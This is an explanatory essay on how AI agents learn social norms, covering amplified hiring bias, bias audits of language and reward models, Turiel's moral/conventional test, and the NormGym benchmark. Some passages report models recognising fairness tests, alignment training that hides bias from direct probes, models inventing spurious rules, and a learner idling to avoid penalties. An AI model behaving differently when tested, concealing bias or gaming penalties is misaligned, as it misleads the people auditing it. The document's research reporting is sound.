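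Where a group approves of discrimination, weighting by approval makes the agent more biased than the people it learns from. Suppose employers choose a man over an equally qualified woman 60 percent of the time, and local raters give choosing the man an approval score of 0.8 and choosing the woman 0.4. An agent that weights how often each choice is made by its approval score will choose the man 75 percent of the time.

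### Two groups of 100 applicants

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for similar jobs. The groups are equally qualified, but employers call back 30 people from A and 20 from B, so B's callback rate is two thirds of A's. Raters then look at each application and the employer's decision. Each decision seems reasonable by itself, so the raters score all 200 decisions at 0.8.

Multiplying the frequency of each decision by its rating then changes nothing:

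new callback rate for A = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.3

The same calculation for B gives 0.2, so the ratio stays at two thirds. A cutoff at 0.5 would keep all 200 decisions, and a tagging system would mark them all as good.

A general preference for callbacks over rejections barely helps. If raters give callbacks 0.9 and rejections 0.6, the callback rates rise to 39 percent for A and 27 percent for B. The odds of a callback are still 1.7 times as high for A, because the ratings multiply both groups' odds by the same amount. If raters gave every other decision 0.8, they would have to give about 0.47 to rejecting someone from B to close the gap. They would have little reason to do so unless they already knew about the gap.

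An agent that ranks applicants could make the gap much wider. If it offers 50 interviews to the applicants with the highest predicted chance of a callback, everyone in A (30 percent) ranks above everyone in B (20 percent), so nobody from B gets an interview.

Detecting the problem requires counting callbacks by group or comparing applicants who differ only in their group. Counting takes a lot of data, because with 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Totals can also mislead when the groups apply to departments in different proportions. Suppose sales calls back 35 percent of applicants from each group and design calls back 10 percent. If 80 people from A and 40 from B apply to sales and everyone else applies to design, the totals are again 30 and 20.

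### Why raters miss discrimination

Single cases are often ambiguous because observers often lack both a case to compare and a standard for what would have been fair. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of seeing a civil servant be unfriendly to an immigrant. The observer may not know how the same official treats everyone else.

In experiments, participants learned a standard for who deserved a pay raise and then flagged decisions that might be biased. They were more likely to suspect discrimination when a decision fit the usual stereotype of it, such as a woman being denied a raise, and when the decision harmed the employee. Raters like these would tend to overlook favoritism, such as an undeserved raise for a man.

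Whether people notice discrimination also depends on how the data is presented. In studies Gilbert describes in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, students looked at salaries and performance in an imaginary company that discriminated by sex in all ten departments. Those who saw all the data in one large table were much more likely to notice the discrimination than those who saw one department at a time. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* reports that people easily spotted discrimination in a department where the better-qualified sex earned less than the other. They had more trouble when the better-qualified sex earned as much or more, but still too little for its qualifications.

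Engineers could tell raters about the overall pattern, but this may not change the ratings much. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), telling participants that hiring decisions were unjust to marginalized groups slightly lowered their ratings of the procedure's fairness but did not affect their other fairness judgments. A similar statement about bail decisions affected more of the ratings.

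### Two algorithms that learned from biased records

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to score job applicants from one to five stars (Dastin, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, 2018). The programs learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 it had emerged that the system's ratings of candidates for technical jobs were not gender-neutral (Recruiter, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, 2018).

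Amazon's automated hiring tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges (Goodman, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*). Amazon eventually shut the project down, though perhaps not only because of bias, since the tool's results were also almost random (Arab News, 2018). Raters might well have approved of every engineer Amazon had hired, and the tool could still have learned that successful applicants rarely mentioned women's colleges.

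Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a program that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated high costs as a sign of serious illness. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Rating individual bills or treatments would not have solved the problem, because the bias came from using cost as a measure of illness.

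### What audits of language models have found

Developers already filter language models by approval on a large scale. In preference training, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Audits of these models can therefore suggest how approval affects bias, although developers also use other kinds of training.

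Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, compared with a gap of 1.6 points in an earlier experiment with large American employers. The 13 models released from 2024 onward either showed no significant gap or favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models also favored women.

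Gao and colleagues think the reversal may be due to changes in how models are trained after they first learn from text. But they compared finished models, so they could not isolate the cause, and only one of those models dated from 2023.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They report that none of 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference they measured.

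The models also recognized the simplest tests. They ranked identical applications under different names as ties every time, and when asked the purpose of such a request, they usually called it a fairness or bias test. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a racial preference. In a disguised version, where the candidates' qualifications varied, the models seldom described the request as a fairness test unless the question offered that answer. The researchers still found no significant racial gap. The data rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study, but only for hiring.

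Other audits find bias, and the results depend heavily on the method. In an earlier study described by the University of Washington, three models that ranked résumés favored white-associated names 85 percent of the time and female-associated names only 11 percent. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which the size and direction of the measured bias depended on how the prompts signaled a person's group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models with downloadable weights favored non-white candidates when job advertisements used inclusive language, but penalized them when advertisements used language about cultural fit.

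Training can also hide a bias. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama 3 70B before and after training meant to align it with human values. On direct questions about stereotypes of Black people, biased answers fell from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. But when the model had to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", it paired "black" with the negative word 64.1 percent of the time before training and 91.4 percent afterward. An unbiased model would do so about half the time.

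Sun and colleagues suggest that the trained model interprets "black" as a color in this task, so its safeguards against racism don't activate. If so, some of the pairings may reflect associations with the color black rather than with Black people. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colors, the biased share was only 38.5 percent. The experiment is good evidence that a model can pass a direct test and fail an indirect one, but weaker evidence about how it would treat job applicants.

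*Aligning to What?* (2025) also concludes that preference training is inadequate for removing subtle biases. It adds that fine-tuning a model on examples beforehand seems to make its biases harder to change.

### Do raters share the bias?

Reward models give indirect evidence about raters because they learn from people's choices. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them on matched texts in mainstream English and African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. The models predicted human preferences about 4 percentage points less accurately in African American Language. When software had translated the texts, all 17 gave higher scores to the mainstream versions. But when people had written both versions, six significantly favored mainstream English and nine favored African American Language. Some of the apparent bias may therefore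 be a reaction to awkward translations.

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it may have learned a bias from its original training text rather than from raters. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found racial and gender bias in reward models trained on various public preference datasets. The patterns depended on the dataset, which suggests that the ratings contributed. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to adopt a particular group's preferences was not enough to fix this.

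Raters can also pick up bias from the agent they are checking. In *No Thoughts Just AI* by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), 528 people read sets of five résumés and chose three candidates to interview. Without AI recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90 percent of the time. People can apparently be fair when they compare candidates side by side, at least in a study. Engineers should therefore collect raters' judgments before showing them the agent's recommendations.

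### Remedies that compare people or groups

In a paired comparison, an engineer gives the agent the same application twice, changes only the applicant's apparent group, and checks whether the decision changes. The same idea can correct training data. If the engineer copies all 200 callback decisions and swaps the group labels in the copies, both groups end up with a callback rate of 25 percent. But the fair rate was 30 percent if employers wrongly rejected ten people from B, and 20 percent if they unfairly favored ten people from A. Swapping labels averages the two groups' rates without determining which group employers treated wrongly.

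The engineer also has to decide what to swap besides the name. If only the name changes, a tool like Amazon's could still mark down graduates of women's colleges. Swapping the college too assumes that it shouldn't affect the decision, which some employers would dispute.

**Fairness constraints** instead require the agent's decisions to meet a numerical standard across groups. Two common standards are equal callback rates among all applicants and equal rates among qualified applicants. They agree when the groups are equally qualified but can conflict otherwise. Suppose 60 people in A and 40 in B are qualified, and employers call back half the qualified people in each group. These decisions meet the second standard but not the first, because the overall callback rates are again 30 and 20 percent. To call back 25 qualified people from each group, employers would have to choose 42 percent of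 those in A and 63 percent of those in B. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether employers should compensate for the unequal opportunities that may have led to the difference in qualifications.

When a program predicts a proxy such as health spending, engineers can change what it predicts. Predicting illness instead would direct help to the sickest patients. That is also a moral choice, since a health system could prioritize the patients who would benefit most.

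Sun and colleagues tried making a smaller Llama model pay more attention to race. They took the internal activity the model produced when a prompt was clearly about race and inserted it while the model was pairing words. This reduced biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The approach conflicts with the view that a fair decision-maker should ignore race.

All of these remedies also require someone to choose which groups to compare. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that leading reward models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but prefer stereotypes about gender and professions. These opposite tendencies could cancel out in an overall bias score, leaving it near zero. Combining occupations can also hide bias. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) analyzed résumé data and estimated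 that unfairness was near zero for most applicants but large for a cluster of roughly 100 to 200. Discrimination against Black applicants was concentrated in particular occupations. An engineer who required only that racial groups have equal average callback rates across all jobs could leave that discrimination in place if Black applicants did better in other occupations.

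## Can observed behavior show whether a rule is moral or conventional?

People who object to racial discrimination in hiring usually think it would be wrong even if the law allowed it. Few of them would think it wrong to ignore an office dress code after the employer dropped it. They treat the ban on discrimination as a moral rule, which applies whatever authorities or local custom say, and the dress code as a conventional rule, which applies only while an authority or custom supports it. An agent that watches the office will see people follow both rules and complain when someone breaks either.

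### Turiel's test

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a way to find out whether someone regards a rule as moral or conventional. He suspected that children can tell the two apart much earlier than Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, two leading researchers on moral development, had believed. Both thought that young children see all rules alike, and Kohlberg held that children under about six think wrong behavior is simply behavior that people punish.

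The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the test. A child hears a short story about a transgression, such as pushing someone off a swing or wearing pajamas to school, and then answers questions like these:

- Was it wrong?
- Would it be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it?
- Would it be wrong at another school, or in another country?
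- Why is it wrong?

If the child thinks the act is wrong whatever the principal says and wherever it happens, Turiel counts the judgment as moral. If the child thinks permission or a change of place would make the act acceptable, he counts it as conventional. Turiel also predicted that children would explain moral rules by harm, injustice or rights, and conventional rules by custom, good order, authority or the risk of punishment.

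Children draw the distinction very early. *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* (2011) describes an experiment by Smetana and Braeges (1990) with toddlers in their third year. Asked whether an act would also be wrong at home and at another day-care center, the toddlers said yes more often about hitting another child than about leaving toys lying around. They did not yet separate the two in any other way. By about three and a half, children also distinguished them by how serious they were and by whether they would be wrong without a rule. Later studies found the same pattern in adults, in several countries and religions, and in children with autism.

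The test shows how people regard a rule, not whether they are right about it. Someone can sincerely believe a rule is moral when it is only a prejudice.

### Harmless taboos

Most early studies used acts that children know from the schoolyard, but Richard Shweder and colleagues interviewed orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India. The participants treated it as a moral offense for a widow to eat fish several times a week, or for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Americans saw nothing wrong with either.

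Turiel and two colleagues replied that the Hindu participants believed these acts did harm. The participants thought the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation, and that eating fish would arouse the widow and might lead her to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit. If the reply is right, Indians and Americans agree that harming people is morally wrong but disagree about which acts harm them.

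Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) therefore asked people whether anyone was hurt. Their stories included a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. They interviewed richer and poorer people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities. Participants in Recife, the poorer and less westernized of the Brazilian cities, were more likely than those in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral offenses. Poorer people in all three cities were also more likely than richer people to do so, and this difference was much larger than the difference between cities.

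Defenders of Turiel object to the questions that Haidt and colleagues asked. One was whether someone should stop or punish the person, but people punish breaches of convention too. The researchers also asked whether the custom would be acceptable in another country, but not whether an authority could permit it. This criticism of the study is fair, but in two later studies (2016 and 2020), Berniūnas and colleagues asked questions much closer to Turiel's about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Participants again gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless.

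Another reply is that Turiel's questions require people to imagine a world with different rules, and some people are better at this than others. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) found that people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. They suggested that this could explain the class difference, but they did not test richer and poorer people.

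### Disgust

Shaun Nichols (2002) proposed that strong feeling, rather than harm, gives some rules their special status. In one of Nichols's stories, a dinner guest spits into his water glass and then drinks from it. Participants' answers about the spitting were closer to their answers about hitting than to their answers about pajamas, and they tended to say the spitting would be wrong even if the hosts had allowed it. Participants who were less easily disgusted were more willing to let the hosts decide.

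Royzman, Leeman and Baron (2009) repeated the experiment and added a question about whether Bill's behavior had negatively affected anyone. Seventy-one percent said that it had affected the other guests, and these participants were more likely to say that the hosts' permission would not make the behavior acceptable. When the researchers measured sensitivity to disgust two weeks before telling the story, that sensitivity no longer predicted the answers. Harm therefore explains this case better than disgust, but only in a loose sense of harm, since spitting only bothers guests who have learned to find it revolting.

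### Harms that an authority allows

In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested the other half of Turiel's theory, which holds that people treat harmful acts as wrong whatever an authority says. They recruited 1,635 adults online and gave each one story in two versions. In one story, a teacher spanks a disruptive pupil. The law and the principal forbid spanking in one version and allow it in the other.

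| Act | Call it OK when an authority allows it | Call it OK when an authority forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing soldiers in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Participants' judgments also depended on when the act took place. Many thought it was acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago, but not in 2004. The difference was smaller for slavery, which 11 percent accepted in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 percent accepted in the American South.

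The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that critics have challenged both the methods and the analysis. In the stories, a teacher who spanks a pupil against the rules also breaks the law and disobeys the principal, so part of the 39-point difference may reflect disapproval of disobedience. The order of the two versions also affected participants' answers to most of the stories. In four of the six cases, a majority still objected when the authority allowed the act.

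Even so, 44 percent accepted spanking once an authority permitted it, far more than Turiel's theory predicts. People seem to agree about hair-pulling and pajamas but disagree about many cases in between. To determine whether a rule is moral, an agent may therefore need to find out how many people consider it moral.

### Why more observations don't help

Suppose an agent watches a school that forbids both hitting and pajamas, and 95 percent of the children comply with each rule every day. The agent wants to know whether people at the school regard the pajama rule as moral (M) or conventional (C). Bayes' rule gives

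P(M | record) / P(C | record) = P(M) / P(C) × P(x₁ | M) / P(x₁ | C) × P(x₂ | M) / P(x₂ | C) × …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the observations. Each ratio on the right compares how well the two hypotheses predict one observation.

The hypotheses differ only in what they predict would happen if the school stopped supporting the rule. While the school supports it, both predict 95 percent compliance. Seeing a child in ordinary clothes therefore multiplies the odds that the rule is moral by 0.95 / 0.95, and seeing a child in pajamas multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.05. Both ratios equal one, so an agent that starts out 50 percent sure the rule is moral will still be 50 percent sure after a million such school days.

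With enough data, a learner that knew exactly how much drivers on the 30 mph road valued their time could in principle detect a weak rule. Similar knowledge would not help here, because the moral and conventional hypotheses predict exactly the same behavior. Changing the method would not help either, because constraint inference, for instance, would represent both pajamas and hitting as forbidden in the same way. The problem is also separate from the gap between "is" and "ought", since whether people consider a rule moral is a fact about them.

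The ratios would differ from 1 if people obeyed moral rules more reliably than conventional ones. But the agent would have to assume this in advance, and traffic suggests that the assumption is unreliable. Drivers almost always follow the convention of keeping to the correct side of the road, but they often break speed limits that protect other people's lives.

An agent that can't tell whether a rule is moral or conventional can at least record that it doesn't know. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) uses a theory of evidence that lets a learner assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. In the paper's example, a child visiting a Texas Roadhouse restaurant for the first time sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody objects, so throwing shells might be required or merely allowed, and the learner assigns its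 belief to "required or optional". It could treat "moral or conventional" the same way, and so avoid confusing a lack of evidence with evenly balanced evidence.

### When a rule changes

Observed behavior can help distinguish a moral rule from a convention once the rule is withdrawn. Suppose a school drops its rule against pajamas. If people regard the rule as moral, 95 percent of children will still come in ordinary clothes. If they regard it as conventional, perhaps 60 percent will, because many children prefer ordinary clothes anyway. Seeing a child in ordinary clothes now multiplies the odds that the rule is moral by about 1.6, and seeing one in pajamas divides them by 8. If four of the first ten children arrive in pajamas, the odds are about 260 to 1 that the rule was a convention.

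That calculation assumes that children respond to the change at once. On the first morning, habit might keep 95 percent of them in ordinary clothes under either hypothesis, which would bring the ratios back to one. Some children may also worry that classmates will laugh, in which case the rule still has social support even though the principal has withdrawn it. To interpret what it sees, the agent needs to know how quickly habits fade and who else still enforces the rule.

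Sweden changed a much more important rule on September 3, 1967, when its traffic switched from the left side of the road to the right. Drivers followed the new rule, but this is fairly weak evidence that they had regarded keeping left as only a convention. Even a driver who believed that keeping left was a sacred duty would have had a good reason to switch, to avoid oncoming traffic, so drivers would have behaved in nearly the same way whichever view they held. It is better evidence that Swedes presumably never thought British drivers were doing wrong by keeping left, but this is an answer to one of Turiel's questions rather than an observation of traffic.

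The convention also has a moral rule behind it, not to endanger other people. That rule required Swedish drivers to keep left on September 2 and right the next day. An agent that saw the side of the road change overnight and concluded that nothing serious was at stake would be wrong.

Changing a rule can also change what people think of it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) discusses gay marriage in the United States, which states legalized at different times. Researchers used the differences in timing to show that legalization itself affected people's attitudes. If people stop objecting to something after it becomes legal, they may have seen the old rule as a convention, or they may have seen it as moral and then changed their minds.

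### Comparing communities

An agent cannot tell whether a rule is moral or conventional by comparing places with different rules. A record of meals in Chicago and Bhubaneswar would show that customs after a father's death vary, but in Shweder's interviews, people in Bhubaneswar regarded theirs as moral. Uniform behavior does not show that a rule is moral either, since people everywhere avoid spoiled meat out of prudence.

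Following the same people from one place to another is more informative. A visitor who takes off her shoes in a Japanese home, but not in her own, apparently treats the rule as local. But she may just want to avoid offending her hosts, and someone who keeps taking off her shoes after returning home may have formed a habit.

The best behavioral evidence probably comes from people who follow a rule that nobody enforces, even though it leaves them substantially worse off. If an official refuses bribes in an office where everyone else takes them, self-interest and custom both favor taking them, and habit alone seems unlikely to explain why the official keeps giving up the money. Such cases are rare, and for the most serious rules the agent may find none. Schools don't suspend the ban on hitting, for example, so Turiel had to ask children to imagine that they did.

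### Do sanctions help?

Turiel's colleagues do not rely on how severely people punish an offense to tell moral rules from conventional ones, because people regard breaches of both as wrong and punishable. Perceived seriousness may even produce some of the difference the test detects. In a conference paper cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported that children no longer told moral and conventional transgressions apart when the two were matched for seriousness.

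People also seriously enforce apparently pointless rules. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) distinguish "important" rules, which directly benefit other people when followed, from "silly" rules, which don't. They ask what an AI system would learn about making arrows from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

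A system that inferred the purpose of an arrow would probably leave out the smoke and ignore the color of the feathers. But when one Awá man made overlong arrows with bright feathers, the others mocked him, and he was the only man who did not socialize with the rest of the village. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, so the rule isn't silly to them. A system that judged rules by the severity of the reaction would rank feather color among the most serious matters in the village, and for the Awá that might be correct.

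Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also built a model of why groups might have such rules. In each round, someone will break a rule unless a bystander is willing to punish them. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is willing and loses 1 if not. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but everyone involved still learns whether the bystander was willing to punish. Silly rules thus let members find out at little risk whether the group will protect them when an important rule is at stake.

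In simulations with groups of 100, those with many silly rules that were easy to uphold were better at surviving a false alarm about enforcement. They also broke up faster when enforcement really had failed, which benefited their members. When silly rules were harder to uphold, groups with many of them collapsed quickly. The model assumes that anyone who punishes one kind of breach also punishes the other, so it can't show that people do this, but it does give a reason why a group might be better off if they did.

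Leibo and colleagues likewise argue that the content of norms is often arbitrary and that arbitrary norms can acquire great moral weight. For example, communities have gone to war over small differences in ritual. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, an action is normative if a community's usual pattern of sanctions backs it, and this applies to a dress code as much as to a ban on violence.

The severity of punishment could still be a weak clue to whether a rule is moral. Suppose that people harshly punish breaches of 30 percent of moral rules and 10 percent of conventional ones. If an agent thought a rule was equally likely to be moral or conventional, learning that people harshly punish breaches of it would make the agent 75 percent sure that the rule was moral. Seeing more harsh punishments would not make it any surer, because it would already know that people enforce this rule harshly.

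The reasons critics give may reveal more than how harshly they react. "You hurt her" suggests a moral rule, and "we don't do that here" suggests a convention. But reasons can also mislead. In a 1991 study by Turiel and colleagues, many American students said that incest would be wrong whatever the law or custom, yet typically explained this by appealing to custom, religion or the biological order rather than to harm. Leibo and colleagues add that people often enforce norms without being able to say why.

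### Giving the agent moral axioms

If an agent can't learn from conduct which rules are moral, its engineers can tell it. Olson proposed doing this by giving agents a few general axioms, and Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tested the proposal with a version of Turiel's question about authority. Four of their system's five axioms forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources. The fifth requires helping others.

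The researchers collected 109 distinct descriptions of transgressions from earlier psychological studies and reversed every judgment. In this "Inverted World", people say that everyone must hit others, talk back to teachers and eat with their fingers. The researchers trained two systems on these reversed judgments, one with the axioms and one without, then asked both what was permissible.

| | With axioms | Without axioms |
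|---|---|---|
| Kept the original moral judgment | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Adopted the Inverted World's convention | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The system with axioms went along with eating with its fingers but refused to hit anyone. Its one mistake about conventions was refusing to talk back to teachers, because its database linked talking back to harm.

The system got all 27 moral prohibitions right but failed six of the seven duties to act, such as helping an injured person. This is because forbidding harm rules out every way of harming, including kicking a dog, but requiring help doesn't require any particular way of helping, such as sharing food. The axiom therefore gave the system no answer when the instruction in the Inverted World was not to share.

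The test favored the axioms somewhat. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fit the axioms, and they added missing concepts to the database by hand. The results show that axioms can protect a judgment against contrary testimony, as long as the system can connect the act to an axiom.

Olson and Forbus do not show that their system can discover which rules people regard as moral. They say their theory should reject the Hindu belief that eating chicken after a funeral is a moral offense, though it could accept the rule as a convention. An agent built this way might follow the rule while living in Bhubaneswar, but it would wrongly expect its neighbors to drop the rule if a local leader said they could.

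### What language models distinguish

Language models are trained on many arguments about right and wrong, including many about what would be wrong even if the law allowed it, so they learn from more than a record of conduct. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined how 14 fairly small models with downloadable weights judge different kinds of norm. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs concerned morality, and others etiquette, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 passed.

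In each model, the researchers found ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that had a large effect on moral answers. Removing these heads' output reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter, both for moral norms, such as those about theft, and for other norms, such as table manners.

Yet after seeing five examples, the models agreed with human raters on which standard applied 81 to 92 percent of the time. Removing the information about the moral standard weakened moral judgments by 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models tested for this. The models thus seem to distinguish a moral matter like theft from a non-moral one like a rude remark, but to make little use of the distinction when they judge them.

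This fits what some philosophers think about people. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys research that has led many to conclude that moral judgment is not a distinctive kind of judgment. But Liga and colleagues did not test what would happen if an authority gave permission to break a rule. A model could use the same components for both kinds of norm and still answer Turiel's questions correctly. It could also label every case correctly and then give way as soon as a user claimed to be in charge. Benchmarks built on arbitrary rules, such as the one in *Reading the Room* (2026), test a different ability, which is whether models can learn a group's rules.

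### What an agent gets wrong without the distinction

To an agent that has only a list of enforced rules, hurting someone is wrong only because it is against the rules, much like double-parking. If a parent told such a household robot that it could slap the children, it would have no reason to refuse. The philosopher Neil Levy has described psychopaths in the same way, but he may be wrong about them. An early study of ten psychopathic offenders found that they did not distinguish moral from conventional offenses, while a later study of 109 offenders found no link between psychopathy and how well they made the distinction.

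An agent that treated every rule as moral would make the opposite mistakes. It would insist on the school uniform after the school had abolished it, and correct guests who eat with their hands. Erring in this direction can also be dangerous. An agent that kept driving on the left after Sweden switched to the right in 1967 would have killed people.

A default based on harm handles both cases. When an authority withdraws a rule, the agent would keep following it only if breaking it would hurt someone. It would refuse to slap the children and would switch to the right side of the road. The default fails where people see a moral offense in something harmless. Suppose the robot runs out of cleaning cloths and one member of the family says it can use the old national flag. No one would be hurt, so the robot would clean the toilet with it. The rest of the family would be appalled, and the robot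 could not have predicted this from anything it had seen them do.

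## Can language models tell an enforced rule from a habit?

An agent that can't tell a moral rule from a convention could still get along in a group if it knew which rules the group enforces. A newcomer has to separate those rules from the many habits that members share but no rule requires. Normative competence is the ability to work out from interaction which rules a group enforces, and to act on them.

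This ability is hard to test in language models because their training data covers waiting lines and table manners, so they may be recalling the rule. Two studies from late 2026 used made-up rules instead, as arbitrary as the Awá's rule about feather color. Their results seem to conflict. A strong model never mistook a habit for the rule in one study, but models in the other copied habits along with the rule, even when copying left them worse off.

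### A newcomer in a simulated café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model into a small grid world, such as a café, with five to nine other agents. The model controls a newcomer with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The other agents are simple programs, and nearly all of them follow a hidden norm. Any agent can break the norm, but a red X immediately marks the offender for everyone to see. The newcomer loses 20 points for a breach and earns 10 for each goal.

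The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step, the model outputs a guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can also learn from another agent's red X.

In the test that follows, the model keeps its final description of the norm but can't revise it. It plays three rounds in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in an unfamiliar setting such as a library. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a newcomer that heads straight for its goals will fail. A round counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

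The 50 norms fall into four families. These are the joint success rates in the café:

| Family | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| Coordination | 16 | The line at the counter bends one step to the left | 66.7% | 20.8% |
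| Allocation | 11 | Each shirt color has its own seating area | 30.3% | 48.5% |
| All | 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0 percent, and four smaller models with downloadable weights scored between 0 and 3.3 percent. The two best models performed about the same in an unfamiliar setting.

The tasks themselves were easy for the strongest models. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose from 44.0 to 90.7 percent, so it could mostly follow the rules but often failed to discover them.

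Li and colleagues also recruited 50 people, who each tried two norms from a random selection of 25. About four people tried each norm, and the success rate was 88 percent when counting only the best person on each. This shows that the tasks are solvable, but it is weak evidence of how well a typical person would do.

The researchers also trained conventional reinforcement learners, one for each norm, for a million steps, and these learned very little from the penalty alone. Without penalties, the simpler version completed every task in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, its task success fell to 10.7 percent, and it spent more than half its steps standing still, which let it avoid a red X without learning the rule.

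### Learning from one's own mistakes

The language models' descriptions of the norm improved most after the newcomer itself broke the norm, less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all after the newcomer saw agents comply. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, although the models kept breaking norms after that. Human participants mostly said they relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence.

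In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must stay more than six squares away from anyone with a different shirt color. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none received an X. The model revised its conclusion only when its own move received a penalty.

The lack of punishment was very strong evidence here that no rule was being enforced, though such evidence is often weak. Even if a community punished only one breach in 20, the chance that 173 breaches would all go unpunished is about 1 in 7,000. In NormGym, where every breach draws an X, a single unpunished move was enough to rule out an enforced rule.

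The design of the test may explain part of this weakness. The prompt described the newcomer's penalties in words, but other agents' penalties appeared only as red marks in a picture. The model's memory also covered only the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps that had involved a sanction, so it soon lost older examples of ordinary compliance. But the short memory can't fully explain the shirt-color mistake, because the last ten steps alone would have contained roughly 30 counterexamples, at about three per step.

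Models also added rules that didn't exist. In Claude Opus 5's final descriptions, 43 percent of the separate rules were spurious, meaning they were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. For example, the model correctly described how the line at the counter should bend, then invented an exit route and several areas to keep out of. Oldenburg and Tan's learner made similar mistakes. Many of these errors don't show up in joint success, because a newcomer can obey an imaginary rule and still reach its goals.

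GPT-5.6 Sol graded these descriptions, including its own. When people checked its scores for how well descriptions matched the norm, they agreed with about 70 percent of the scores and disagreed with 14 percent.

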